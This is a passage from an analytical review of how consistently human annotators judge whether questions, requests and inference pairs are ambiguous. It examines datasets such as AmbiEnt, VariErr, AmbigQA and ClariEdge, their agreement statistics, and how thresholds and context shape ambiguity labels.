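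The distractors were meant to catch workers who accepted everything, and workers accepted them 46.7% of the time. This is less bad than it looks, because some distractors were reasonable paraphrases. For the wedding example, the translation program produced "It is March, and they are to be married in December", a slightly looser version of the original, which eight of nine workers accepted. For a sentence about "more interesting seminars next quarter", it produced one about "many more exciting conventions in the next half", which only one of nine accepted. Because the 46.7% averages over reasonable paraphrases and botched translations, it doesn't measure how often workers accept a wrong reading. To measure that, Liu and colleagues would have needed distractors that were definitely wrong but still tempting.

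The experiment also included no sentences with only one reading, so there is nothing to compare the 96.7% with. Specialists had already labelled every example ambiguous, after a selection process that removed many of the doubtful cases. If workers had also accepted two proposed readings of a clear sentence 90% of the time, the 96.7% would be much less impressive. For about a tenth of the examples, a majority of the workers disagreed with the original labelling, either by not accepting every reading or by choosing a different label for one of the rewrites.

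*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) studied whether people accept several readings of texts that nobody had labelled ambiguous in advance, although earlier annotators had disagreed about all of them. Four annotators gave one or more labels to each of 500 inference pairs and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label. They were not told who had written each one.

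Of the explanations, 82.8% were accepted by at least two of the three other annotators. If each annotator had accepted explanations as often as AmbiEnt's workers did, nearly all would have passed. Annotators accepted only 88.6% of their own explanations on review. For 129 of the 878 combinations of pair and label that annotators had chosen, nobody who had chosen the label still accepted their own explanation for it. Some of these explanations were obvious slips. One annotator, for example, had attached an explanation about a speaker who "does not understand" to a sentence about Jesuits in Asia. The average number of labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50 after annotators reviewed their own explanations, and it was 1.28 counting only the labels that other annotators accepted.

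So when people look again at a disagreement, they sometimes find a second reading and sometimes find a mistake. AmbiEnt's experiment couldn't reveal much about mistakes because specialists had written and checked all the readings beforehand. (Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 once they kept only explanations that colleagues accepted. Some of that rise is automatic, since dropping the labels that most people reject is bound to make the remaining ones agree better.)

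Annotators can also be too generous in accepting each other's reasons. In one VariErr item, the premise is that a newspaper insert can cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text mentions cents and not dollars. On rereading, she rejected her own reason, but two of her three colleagues accepted it. She was surely right to reject it, since a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one.

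People's wishes can also affect which readings they accept. According to the abstract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cool Forthcoming Article*, Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani asked nearly 1,000 law students whether statutes were ambiguous and found that the students' policy preferences strongly biased their answers. A passage quoted in Litigation and Trial's *univ of chicago professors and judges debate ambiguity about ambiguity* (2010) extends this finding to judgments of whether two readings are plausible, which is close to what AmbiEnt's workers had to decide. Those Mechanical Turk workers had no stake in the date of an imaginary wedding, but annotators of requests might have a mild stake in their labels if they find clarifying questions tiresome and know that an "ambiguous" label will produce more of them.

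Requests also differ from the statements in a sentence pair, because a request comes from a user who wants one thing and could get another. The most comparable study on requests is *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), in which three annotators judged whether 172 model-generated interpretations of ambiguous requests fitted the answers given with them. Over 90% of their judgments were positive, but an interpretation can fit its answer even if no user would ever intend it.

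AmbiEnt's experiment still shows that a split vote is poor evidence that people reject each other's readings. Nearly all of the seven workers who divide four to three over "next December" accept both dates when they see them. The experiment also shows that much of the disagreement over these texts disappears once everyone works from the same reading, so most of it can't have come from carelessness or confusion about the task. We can reasonably expect similar results for requests whose ambiguity lies in a word or phrase, although nobody in the experiment labelled such a request. There is less reason to expect them for vague requests, because Liu and colleagues removed vague examples.

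### The same label for different readings

Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, want researchers to take AmbiEnt's approach further. They argue that a system for natural language inference should first detect whether a pair is ambiguous, then identify the type of ambiguity and write out the readings before choosing a label for each. They present no new data. In their view, ambiguity in the text is the most reliable sign that people really interpret it differently, whereas disagreement that comes from unclear instructions or annotators' habits needs more scrutiny.

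But they also concede that there is no established method for telling these causes apart. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AmbiEnt separates ambiguity from subjectivity, unless the separation depends on specialists having listed the readings first, which seems to be the case. Jayaweera and Dorr say that ambiguity in the text requires no outside filtering, yet AmbiEnt needed two linguists and a panel of authors, who together discarded over 40% of the generated pairs. If annotators disagreed about a new request, somebody would have to do that work again before anyone could say what kind of disagreement it was.

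Annotators may also choose the same label while interpreting the text differently. The evidence comes from *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023), which collected 1,415 explanations for 122 inference pairs. Annotators explained their own labels, so these explanations are more likely to contain their actual reasons than explanations that somebody else supplies later.

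In one pair, the premise is a speaker complaining of being sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators called this a contradiction for different reasons. One took both sentences to be about the same season, and her reason was that the speaker is sick of winter, not summer. The other thought that someone who hates winter for its dead leaves probably loves summer, so he took the sentences to be about two different seasons. A kappa calculated from their labels would count them as agreeing because the labels match.

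Jiang and colleagues found 16 cases like this, in about 13% of their pairs. This figure only roughly indicates how common such cases are. Most of the pairs were in the study because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. Explanations also counted as different if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions, but two people can focus on different words and still have the same reading. *LiTEx* (2025), which sorts such explanations into types, notes the converse problem, that people can highlight the same words and explain them differently.

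*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports a larger count, from a study in which the same annotators judged a hypothesis once against a text and once against an image. It examined 850 pairs of explanations, all for items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed between the two versions. In 157 pairs the annotator kept the label but changed the reason, and in 234 both stayed much the same. So the reason changed in about 40% of the pairs where the label did not. This is less surprising than two people reading one sentence in two ways, because the annotators had new evidence, but the labels alone would not have revealed it.

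AmbiEnt also misses such cases, because it counts a text as ambiguous only if its readings lead to different labels, and both readings of the winter example lead to "contradiction". The same thing can happen with requests, as it did with Ruth and Tom, but in their case a form with a space for each annotator's chosen date would reveal the difference.

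## How far do annotators agree when asked directly whether a request is ambiguous?

Neither AmbigQA nor AmbiEnt has a published figure for how far annotators agreed on whether an item has one reading or several. At least seven other research groups have asked people roughly this yes-or-no question, and their published kappas range from 0.26 to 0.92. Most of that spread appears to come from differences in which items the annotators saw and how much help they had with them. Neither the lowest nor the highest figure is a good guide to how often people would agree about the requests an assistant receives.

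Three of the studies used questions that people had written for other purposes. *Abg-CoQA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) took its questions from conversations about a story or article. *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and colleagues, 2022) used questions about photographs, and *Building a Dataset for Automatically Learning to Detect Questions Requiring Clarification* (Lauriola, Small and Moschitti, 2022) used questions from Quora. In a fourth study, *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), linguists judged sentences from meeting summaries.

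The other three built or filtered their items with ambiguity in mind. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) introduces ClariEdge, a set of conversations in which the user's last question is either ambiguous or clear. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) created VagueBench by deleting information from real queries to an assistant. *MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025) collected questions that take several steps to answer and that language models had already judged ambiguous.

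| Source | Task | Who judged | How items were chosen | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Questions about a passage | Two Mechanical Turk workers | A model failed on them when it saw only part of the conversation | Cohen's kappa, 68 items | 0.26 |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Questions about a photograph | Two local annotators; five Mechanical Turk workers | Earlier annotators had called them ambiguous and given differing answers | Pairwise agreement, not corrected for chance | 79.5%; 73.5% |
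| Lauriola and colleagues | Quora questions | Three Mechanical Turk workers | Mostly ones that a classifier rated likely to need clarification | Unanimous verdicts (worked out from published counts) | About 88% |
| Koupaee and colleagues | Summary sentences | Two linguists, then two experts | Nearly all the sentences in an existing dataset | Cohen's kappa, 770 items | About 0.40 before the experts' review, 0.73 after |
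| He and colleagues | Last question of a conversation | Two of the authors | 20 ambiguous, 20 hard but clear, 40 easy and clear | Cohen's kappa, 80 items | 0.875 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Queries to an assistant | Two graduate students | Researchers had deleted information from all of them | Share on which each would ask, 100 items | 96% to 100% |
| Park and colleagues | Multi-step questions | Five annotators | Several language models had unanimously called them ambiguous | Fleiss's kappa, 60 items | 0.92 |

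### Ambiguity that nobody planned

One passage that Guo and colleagues used mentions Meryl Streep's role in *Out of Africa* as Karen Blixen, a Danish woman living in Kenya. The conversation turns to what type of character Streep played, and the next question is "What did she do?" The answer is that she tried to run a coffee plantation and had a love affair if "she" means Blixen, or that she acts if "she" means Streep.

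Most questions in such conversations are clear, so Guo and colleagues looked for questions that were likely to be ambiguous. They picked those that a model answered correctly after reading the whole conversation but wrongly after reading only the last exchange or two. The annotators also saw only one or two exchanges. Even after this selection, they marked just 994 of 8,615 questions (11.5%) as ambiguous.

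The kappa of 0.26 comes from 68 questions that two workers both judged. If each worker flagged about 11.5% of them, or about eight questions, the two would have agreed on roughly 85% of the questions, but each would have flagged only about a third of the questions the other flagged. With so few flags, the kappa is imprecise. Its standard error would be around 0.2, so the true kappa could plausibly be close to zero or well above 0.5.

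The form may have contributed to the low figure. It explained "ambiguous" as "you are not sure what the question is asking", but workers were instructed to take a general viewer's perspective and not give personal opinions. A worker who noticed both Streep and Blixen but felt sure the question was about Blixen had no obvious box to tick. Some workers evidently used "ambiguous" for questions they mostly understood. In 11% of cases, the clarifying question they wrote had only one possible reply, and Guo and colleagues explain that these workers mainly wanted to confirm a very likely reading.

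Guo and colleagues argue that the low agreement doesn't hurt the quality of the labels. People's answers to the ambiguous questions overlapped with an F1 of 65.3% without a clarification and 75.2% with one. But the two scores come from different questions, one set from the development data and the other from the test data, and there is no comparable score for clear questions. Workers who agreed that a question was ambiguous didn't always agree about why. When a second worker wrote a clarifying question for an item already marked ambiguous, about a quarter of the sampled pairs addressed different ambiguities.

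Stengel-Eskin and colleagues gave their annotators more information: a photograph, a question about it and up to ten answers from other people. The annotators decided whether those answers responded to one underlying question or several. For one photograph, for example, some answers named a species and others a colour. Two local annotators agreed on 79.5% of the questions in a pilot. Among five Mechanical Turk workers, pairs agreed on 73.5% on average, with a range of 62.5% to 80%.

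These percentages include chance agreement. The paper defines them as the share of examples that both annotators marked ambiguous, but joint verdicts of "not ambiguous" presumably count too. If annotators called between a quarter and a half of the pilot questions ambiguous, kappa would be about 0.45 to 0.59 for the local pair and 0.29 to 0.47 for the workers. A quarter matches the rate in the main run, where workers marked 307 of 1,249 questions as ambiguous and skipped the rest. Only one worker judged each question in that run, so agreement on the 307 can't be calculated. The authors then checked the 307 by hand, and the final dataset has 241 questions, including some from the pilots.

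All 1,249 questions came from a pool that earlier annotators had labelled ambiguous, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had ranked them to put those most likely to be ambiguous first. Annotators still judged three quarters of them not ambiguous, partly because the earlier annotators had also used "ambiguous" when the photograph didn't show the answer. When annotators did call a question ambiguous, they grouped its answers in much the same way, with an F1 of 92.2 for the local pair and 88.4 for the workers. These scores are a little inflated because software had already sorted the answers into groups that annotators only had to correct.

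Lauriola and colleagues asked three workers whether each Quora question was intelligible and, if so, whether it required clarification. They report no kappa but publish the label counts under two rules. By majority vote, 1,777 of 21,984 intelligible questions required clarification. When they kept only unanimous verdicts, 248 of 14,515 did. Requiring unanimity removed 86% of the questions labelled as needing clarification but only 29% of the others.

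Some of that loss comes from workers who disagreed about whether a question was intelligible. Excluding those cases leaves the 16,508 questions that all three workers accepted as intelligible, which appear to include the 14,515. At least one worker wanted clarification for 2,241 of these questions, but all three did for only 248. The workers agreed unanimously on 88% of the 16,508, and in nearly all of those cases they agreed that no clarification was needed. Fleiss's kappa would be between about 0.2 and 0.5, depending on how many of the split votes were two to one in favour of clarification.

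Lauriola and colleagues overrule their workers on several questions and describe the workers' verdicts as errors. Only one worker wanted clarification for "Is Coke Zero better than Coke?", but the researchers side with that worker because "better" could refer to taste or to sugar. None of the workers wanted clarification for a question about removing subtitles from an episode, but the researchers would ask which streaming service the person uses. These disagreements look more like differences over how much an assistant should guess than like errors. One reply could cover both readings of the Coke question, as with AmbigQA's question about red bell peppers.

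Expertise alone doesn't remove the disagreement. In a study by Koupaee and colleagues, linguists worked from detailed instructions and a list of 16 types of ambiguity, and their kappa was about 0.40. The final dataset has 131 ambiguous sentences out of 770. If each linguist flagged a similar share, that kappa would mean each flagged only about half of the sentences that the other did.

Two experts then read both linguists' responses and made the final decisions, and kappa was then about 0.73. Koupaee and colleagues say this shows the importance of adjudication. But the 0.73 presumably measures agreement between people who had read the same two opinions before deciding, so the 0.40 is the figure to compare with the others in the table.

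The linguists were also answering a broader question than whether a sentence has several readings, because they flagged anything that made it hard to check against its source. In one of the paper's examples, the source states only that parents rescued a boy from a pit, while the summary says they jumped in. The summary sentence has a single reading, but it is hard to tell whether the source supports it. Implicit reasoning of this kind accounts for 29% of the sentences they labelled ambiguous.

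### Requests with something taken out

In VagueBench, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points, with a focus on its economic implications, becomes "Help me work on this article" in the version Zhang and colleagues call "fully vague". The "intent-vague" version keeps the bullet points and the focus but replaces "summarize" with "work on". Two graduate students each judged 50 queries of each kind. One would have asked a clarifying question for 98% of the intent-vague queries and the other for 96%. Both would have asked one for every fully vague query.

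The students saw the complete query next to the vague one, which probably made a large difference. Someone who types "Palo Alto Japanese food" may just want a list of restaurants. In VagueBench, the user who types this is planning a business dinner at around $120 a head and would like a private room. Anyone who knows this can see that a plain list will disappoint. An assistant sees only the four words, as would an annotator in an ordinary labelling task.

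The students also judged only queries with something missing. An annotator who wanted to ask about everything would have scored 100%, and without any complete queries in the sample it is impossible to tell such a person from a discerning one. Kappa is no help here. On the 50 intent-vague queries, one student declined to ask once and the other twice. If the first student's query was one of the second's two, kappa is 0.66, and if it wasn't, kappa is −0.03. On the fully vague queries it is undefined. (The paper does report a kappa of 0.87 between the students, but that is for which pieces of information a query contains.)

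Zhang and colleagues compare the students' answers with those of a language model that asked about only 1.6% of the intent-vague queries, and conclude that the model is suppressing questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the model never saw the complete queries. Still, none of the seven models they tested asked about more than 11% of the fully vague queries, which seems too few for requests as bare as "Help me work on this article".

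Park and colleagues kept a question only if four language models agreed that it had a particular type of ambiguity and three models later approved the finished item. Human annotators then judged 60 of the remaining questions, deciding whether each had the ambiguity the dataset assigned to it. AmbiEnt's workers did a similar task when they accepted readings that somebody else had found, and agreement was similarly high.

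Agreement may have been slightly lower than the reported kappa of 0.92. The annotators answered yes for 94%, 94% and 92% of the questions in the three types of ambiguity, with 20 questions per type. These must be percentages of individual votes, because majority verdicts on 20 questions would give multiples of 5%. The three types therefore received 6, 6 and 8 "no" votes out of 100 each. However those votes were distributed across the questions, Fleiss's kappa could not have been above about 0.81. That would still be high, but the models had already removed most of the doubtful cases before the annotators saw the questions.

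### Four ratings cut down to two

A yes-or-no question forces annotators to choose a threshold, which a scale partly avoids. *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) describes a challenge on when a system should ask clarifying questions and how it should generate them. In the challenge's dataset, ClariQ, each search request is rated from 1 to 4 for how much it needs clarification.

Researchers training a model to recognise ambiguous requests may need to convert the scale into two classes. One conversion labels ratings of 3 and 4 "ambiguous" and ratings of 1 and 2 "not ambiguous". "Tell me about Obama family tree" has a rating of 2, so it becomes "not ambiguous". Yet ClariQ lists several things a person might want from it, including a *TIME* photo essay, the origins of Barack Obama's parents and grandparents, and biographical information about his mother. The low rating may well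 be right, because a general overview would satisfy many of these users. But the conversion equates a low need for clarification with having only one reading.

The cut also changes how much annotators appear to disagree. Suppose Ruth and Owen rate 100 requests, give the same rating to 60 and differ by one point on the other 40. If 30 of those 40 pairs of ratings are a 2 and a 3, Ruth and Owen will disagree about 30 requests after the cut. If all 40 pairs are a 1 and a 2, or a 3 and a 4, they will agree about every request. The first case seems more realistic for requests that are hard to classify, since people who are unsure tend to use the middle of a scale.

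Thresholds probably also affect estimates of how common ambiguity is. Lauriola and colleagues estimate that a little over 5% of the questions people put to a virtual assistant need clarification. Zhang and colleagues found that over half of 5,000 queries to a commercial assistant lacked critical information, and Park and colleagues classify 61.7% of a sample of questions to chatbots as ambiguous. People use these systems differently, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

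### Where ClariEdge's four disagreements fell

The studies in the table differ in so many ways that comparing them can't establish why agreement varies. Guo and colleagues got an agreement of 0.26. He and colleagues later followed the same procedure for measuring agreement and got 0.875, but they used authors instead of crowdworkers and composed questions instead of natural ones. Either change could have affected the result. Comparing items within ClariEdge is more useful because the same two people judged easy and hard items under the same instructions.

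The hard clear items came from failed attempts to write ambiguous questions. He and colleagues prompted a language model to continue existing conversations with a question that could refer to more than one thing. Human reviewers then separated the questions that really were ambiguous from those whose meaning was settled by the conversation, which became the hard clear items. For example, "When are the services of this division available?" is clear if the user has said which division they work in. The easy clear items are ordinary questions such as "What is the capital of France?"

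Some of the hard items are debatable. In one, a user who has been discussing several options asks "Price?", and He and colleagues call this clear because they take the user to mean all of them. That is a sensible default, but the user could equally mean the last option mentioned, so an annotator could reasonably call the question ambiguous.

The two authors disagreed about 4 of the 80 sampled questions, and all 4 were among the 20 hard clear items. If every question had been equally likely to cause a disagreement, the chance of this would be about 1 in 330. The overall kappa depends heavily on what accompanies those 20 items:

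| Items included | Number | Disagreements | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard clear | 20 | 4 | 80% | 0 or slightly below |
| Hard clear and ambiguous | 40 | 4 | 90% | 0.80 |
| All three categories | 80 | 4 | 95% | 0.875 |

(The kappas in the first two rows assume that both authors gave the other 60 questions the labels they have in the dataset. On that assumption, the published 0.875 is possible only if the authors never both called the same hard item ambiguous.)

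The authors behave the same way in every row, and only the items grouped with the hard ones change. The zero in the first row mostly reflects how lopsided those 20 items are, so the disagreement rate of 20% is more informative. That is four times the overall rate of 5%, although with only 20 items the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. If half of a dataset consisted of questions like these, we would expect the same two people to disagree on 10% of it.

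The rest of the table fits the same pattern. Agreement is high when the researchers made the right label clear in advance, by deleting information that made a query clear, keeping only questions that several models labelled ambiguous, or adding many questions that are easy to judge. It is lower for the natural questions in Abg-CoQA, the photograph pilots and the Quora corpus, and for the linguists' independent judgments of summaries. We can only infer that the pattern holds for requests to an assistant, because VagueBench is the only one of these datasets made from such requests, and its annotators could see the complete query.

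The hard items also have a disproportionate effect on a model. He and colleagues found that leaving them out of the training data sharply reduced a model's accuracy on borderline questions, so the model relies on these labels to learn where to draw the line. The training set has 742 hard items, and at a disagreement rate of 20%, the two authors would disagree about roughly 150 of them. They would also disagree on about 16 of the 79 in the test set. The fine-tuned model's accuracy is 96.6%, or about 13 mistakes on the 383 test questions, so the test set may have more contested labels than there are errors left to fix.

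## Why do careful people disagree about whether a request is ambiguous?

Two ClariEdge researchers disagreed about 4 of 20 hard questions, even though they were applying their own team's instructions. Carelessness is unlikely to explain all four. Careful annotators can disagree about a request for very different reasons, and their labels don't show which reason applies. Some of these disagreements would disappear if the annotators compared notes, but others would remain however much more information they had.

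### A missed fact or a slip

In Lee and colleagues' dataset, "When did the Simpsons first air on television?" counts as ambiguous because the family first appeared in a short cartoon on 19 April 1987, and their prime-time show began on 17 December 1989. An annotator who has never heard of the shorts will call the question clear. She may have exactly the same standards as a colleague who calls it ambiguous, and she would probably change her verdict if he mentioned the shorts.

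Lee and colleagues reviewed 1,679 AmbigQA questions, adding missing answers to 56 and correcting wrong or outdated answers to 73. Only 15 questions changed from clear to ambiguous because the original annotation had overlooked a reading, so most of the missing answers can't have caused that change. If a question already has two known readings, finding a third doesn't change its label.

An annotator can also make a mistake even when she has all the information she needs. To find badly formed search queries, Lee and colleagues used software that looked for signs of a truncated sentence. It flagged "what kind of word is and", which seems to break off halfway but is a complete question about the word "and". The researchers checked 6,336 of the flagged queries by hand and confirmed only 1,511 as defective. A tired annotator could easily make the same mistake. Slips seem to be fairly common even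 among trained people, since VariErr's annotators rejected about one in nine of their own explanations when they reread them.

### How unlikely is too unlikely?

Annotators can also agree on the facts and still disagree about the label. Suppose Ruth and Owen both think 85% of the users who send a certain request mean A and 15% mean B. Owen counts a reading if more than 10% of users would mean it, so he labels the request ambiguous. Ruth counts a reading only if more than 20% would, so she labels it clear.

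Careful annotators would agree that a request is clear if 5% of users meant the less common reading, and that it is ambiguous if 30% did. They disagree only when that share is between 10% and 20%, so how often they disagree depends on how many such requests the dataset contains.

The same pair of labels could also come from a disagreement about what users mean. Nadia and Tom might both use a cutoff of 15%, but she thinks 20% of users mean B and he thinks 10% do. A record of what users turned out to want would settle their disagreement, but not Ruth and Owen's, because Ruth and Owen already accept the same figure.

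A cutoff applied to each reading separately can also give odd results. If 60% of users mean one thing and the other 40% are split evenly among eight alternatives, each alternative gets 5%. Ruth and Owen would both call the request clear, even though 40% of users mean something else.

Cutoffs are hard to isolate in people, but there is an example involving language models. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models the same written definition of ambiguity and asked them whether each of 1,000 AmbigQA questions was ambiguous. GPT-4 flagged 15% of the questions that AmbigQA labels ambiguous and about 6% of the rest, while GPT-4o flagged 80% and 62%. Overall, GPT-4 flagged about 11% of the questions and GPT-4o about 72%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 61%.

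Signal detection theory separates a judge's cutoff from the judge's ability. It assumes that each question produces a noisy impression of ambiguity, and that the judge answers "ambiguous" when the impression is strong enough. The statistic d′ measures how well these impressions distinguish ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones, and is 0 for someone who is guessing. The published percentages give a d′ of 0.53 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for GPT-4o, so the two models were about equally bad at telling AmbigQA's classes apart and differed almost entirely in their cutoffs.

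There is weaker evidence of the same thing in people. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) studied 50 descriptions of what makes a good school essay, such as "the ideas should be well argued". They kept data from 62 participants, who each rated ten descriptions on a five-point scale for how many interpretations they allowed. Individual ratings agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34 (like kappa, this corrects for chance). But the average ratings put the descriptions in nearly the same order as a separate ranking task, with a correlation of 0.91.

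We would expect this if people ranked the criteria in a broadly similar order but differed over where "very open to interpretation" begins. But averaging also cancels out random inconsistency, so the study can't separate different cutoffs from noise. It also used essay criteria rather than requests, although a request could easily include one, such as "make it well argued".

### A reading or a new request?

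AmbigQA contains the question "Who is the girl in ZZ Top's 'Legs' video?" Its workers wrote two rewrites, one about a salesgirl and one about the "Eliminator girls", who are three different women. For AmbigQA-HQ, Tang and colleagues replaced these with four, about the shoe-store clerk, the dark-haired girl, the girl wearing black and the girl wearing red.

"Wearing red" isn't in the original question, and Tang and colleagues rejected "first woman" as a reading of the question about quad jumps on the grounds that it, too, added a restriction. They could reply that "the first" already picks out one person, whereas "the girl" could be any of four until somebody says which. That seems a good answer, but an annotator might still think that "the girl" is obviously the clerk, because the video tells her story, and that anyone who wants the name of the girl in red is asking a different question.

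Tang and colleagues use a formal rule called faithfulness. A rewrite is faithful if its answer is also a valid answer to the original question. The rule is good at catching irrelevant rewrites. If someone asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, a rewrite about who voiced Mowgli fails because it has the wrong answer. The rule helps much less with contested rewrites, because applying it requires a list of valid answers to the original question. To judge whether the "first woman" rewrite of "Who landed the first quad jump?" is faithful, an annotator must already have decided whether that woman's name is a correct answer to the original question.

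Even people who accept the same readings may group them differently. Holter and colleagues asked participants to explain in a sentence how they would interpret each description, then had two coders group together explanations that would pick out the same essays. One participant took "each claim has some evidence behind it" to require "facts, statistics, quotes, or specific real-world examples", and another looked for "examples or facts". Holter and colleagues treat these as the same, but an essay that used only quotations as evidence might satisfy the first and fail the second.

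The coders often disagreed about which explanations expressed the same interpretation. Their groupings had an adjusted Rand index of 0.24, where 1 means identical groups and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their counts of interpretations were usually similar, differing by at most one for 70% of the descriptions. For a yes-or-no label, the disagreement about grouping matters most when there are only one or two groups, because a single merge or split can then change the label.

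### Different instructions

Billy Preston is the name of both a musician and a basketball player. "What does Billy Preston play?" is ambiguous on almost any definition, because the answer could be the piano or basketball. But "What country is Billy Preston from?" has the same answer for both men, who are American. An annotator following the guidelines of Lee and colleagues wouldn't flag that question as ambiguous, because its interpretations don't produce conflicting answers. An annotator told to flag any name shared by two people would flag it, and both would have followed their instructions correctly.

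Su and Cardie list "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" as an example of ambiguous scope, since the answer could be Europe, the Western Front or a single battlefield. Lee and colleagues merge answers that give the same place at different levels of detail, so they would probably call this question clear. Su and Cardie report that people frequently cite missing scope when they explain why a question is ambiguous. If that is typical, the two sets of guidelines conflict over one of the most common reasons for calling a question ambiguous.

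Most of Lee and colleagues' changes to AmbigQA's labels came from their new definition, not from overlooked readings. This suggests that changing the instructions can affect many more labels than searching for missed readings does. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, since a narrow definition also disqualifies many of the readings that such a search would find. Even with shared instructions, two authors sometimes couldn't settle a case by discussion, and the team called on a third.

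### Who is asking?

*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes that ambiguity is "a function of both the interpreter and the query". Its main example is "Where is the world cup going to be?" Most people who ask this want to know the host country, but fans who live there already know that and may want to know which cities will host matches.

The people who typed AmbigQA's questions into Google presumably believed they had given enough information, but AmbigQA's workers, who saw the questions later and without their context, labelled about half of them ambiguous. From this, Cole and colleagues suggest that all queries may be somewhat ambiguous, and that out of context there may be no fundamental difference between ambiguous and unambiguous ones. They conclude that a model should first establish exactly which question it is answering.

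The World Cup example shows that different askers can mean different things by the same question. Whether the question is ambiguous to an interpreter depends on what she knows about the asker. Someone who knows that it comes from a fan in the host country may find it clear, while someone with no idea where it came from has two readings to consider. An annotator usually has no information about the asker, so she has to imagine one. If Owen imagines a local fan and Ruth imagines a casual viewer abroad, they may well label the question differently.

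Cole and colleagues' other example, "Who won more games between the Packers and the Bears?", is less convincing. The answer changes over time, but everyone who asks presumably wants the record up to the day they ask, so the date doesn't change what they mean. Annotators who know when the user sent the question have one less reason to disagree.

### Predicting the labels

If ambiguity depends on an interpreter whom AmbigQA doesn't describe, its labels should be hard to predict from the questions alone. Cole and colleagues tried to predict them using several confidence scores from PaLM, a Google language model. The best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for always answering "ambiguous".

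Later results are only slightly better. In Su and Cardie's sample, 57.5% of the questions are labeled "ambiguous", so a model that always gave that answer would be right 57.5% of the time. Their figures for the two classes imply that GPT-4.1, the most accurate model when given only the question, was right about 64% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate with retrieved Wikipedia passages, was right about 67% of the time. All ten models tested are now much less capable than the best current models.

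Earlier methods for detecting ambiguity often have a language model rephrase a question several ways and check whether the answers change. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, thought this might remove the ambiguity, because the model may settle on one reading as it rephrases the question. They instead made small changes that don't require understanding the question, such as replacing a word with a synonym or adding a stock phrase at the beginning.

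Six methods were tested on 500 AmbigQA questions, each with a Wikipedia passage, using three open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Their AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question receives a higher ambiguity score than a randomly chosen unambiguous one, and guessing gives 0.5. One of the new methods scored 0.63 on the smallest model, but 0.50 and 0.52 on the other two. The same method scored 0.75 to 0.79 on a set of questions about photographs, so it can detect some kinds of ambiguity, but it doesn't detect the kind in AmbigQA very well.

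These results fit what Cole and colleagues proposed, but they also fit other explanations. For example, a label may depend on whether a worker happened to read the paragraph with the second date, which nobody could tell from the question. It is also unclear how high a score to expect. AmbigQA's published figures imply that when two people worked on a question, they gave the same verdict somewhere between 66% and 93% of the time, so a model that is right 67% of the time could be almost as good as a second worker or much worse.

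GPT-4o's verdicts on AmbigQA's disambiguated questions are equally hard to interpret. Workers wrote these questions to have only one answer, yet GPT-4o labeled about 65% of them ambiguous when it was given no passages. Nearly every question may have another reading if one looks hard enough. Or GPT-4o may label questions ambiguous too readily, as suggested by its giving that label to 62% of ordinary single-answer questions.

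### World ambiguity and model ambiguity

Tang and colleagues define ambiguity relative to an interpreter. They distinguish the answers a question allows from those a particular model can supply. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. One model may be able to give both answers, while another can give only the one for the 2016 film.

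For a question x, they define two sets of answers:

W(x) = {y : p\*(y | x) > 0}

M(x) = {y in W(x) : p(y | x) > 0}

p\* is the true distribution of answers to the question, which nobody can observe directly, and p is the model's distribution. W is therefore the set of all correct answers, and M is the subset that the model can produce. World ambiguity is the number of answers in W, and model ambiguity is the number in M. The snake question is ambiguous in the world because W contains at least two names. It is ambiguous for the first model but not for the second, whose M contains only Johansson.

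To estimate M, Tang and colleagues asked each model every disambiguated version of a question ten times and counted an answer if at least nine of the ten replies matched it. More capable models tended to have larger sets, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set on AmbigQA. Errors in AmbigQA's answers may explain some of the shortfall. *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (2024) had already applied the same general idea, trying to train models to deal with ambiguous questions based on the ambiguity the model itself perceives.

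Tang and colleagues apply the distinction only to models, but it seems to describe annotators just as well. An annotator who has seen only the 2016 film is in the same position as the second model. Her label reflects the readings she knows, but the dataset records it as a fact about the question. Combining several annotators' lists of readings should give a result closer to W than any one person's list.

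The distinction leaves out some important cases. A model may have learned that there are two films but not who voiced the snake in one of them. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that M doesn't count such a reading, though it could still be sensible to ask which film the user means. If the model has learned about only one film, the question may be unambiguous for it, but a user thinking of the 1967 version still gets the wrong name.

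World ambiguity is also less definite than it looks in the formula. Cate Blanchett voiced the snake in *Mowgli: Legend of the Jungle*, a 2018 film based on the same stories. A few people who ask about "the Jungle Book" are probably thinking of that film and have forgotten its title. If any probability above zero is enough, her name arguably belongs in W, yet in the example W contains only two names. Tang and colleagues do say that, for models, only "non-negligible" probabilities count in practice, but Ruth and Owen's disagreement is about which probabilities are negligible.

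### Are the legitimate readings simply fixed?

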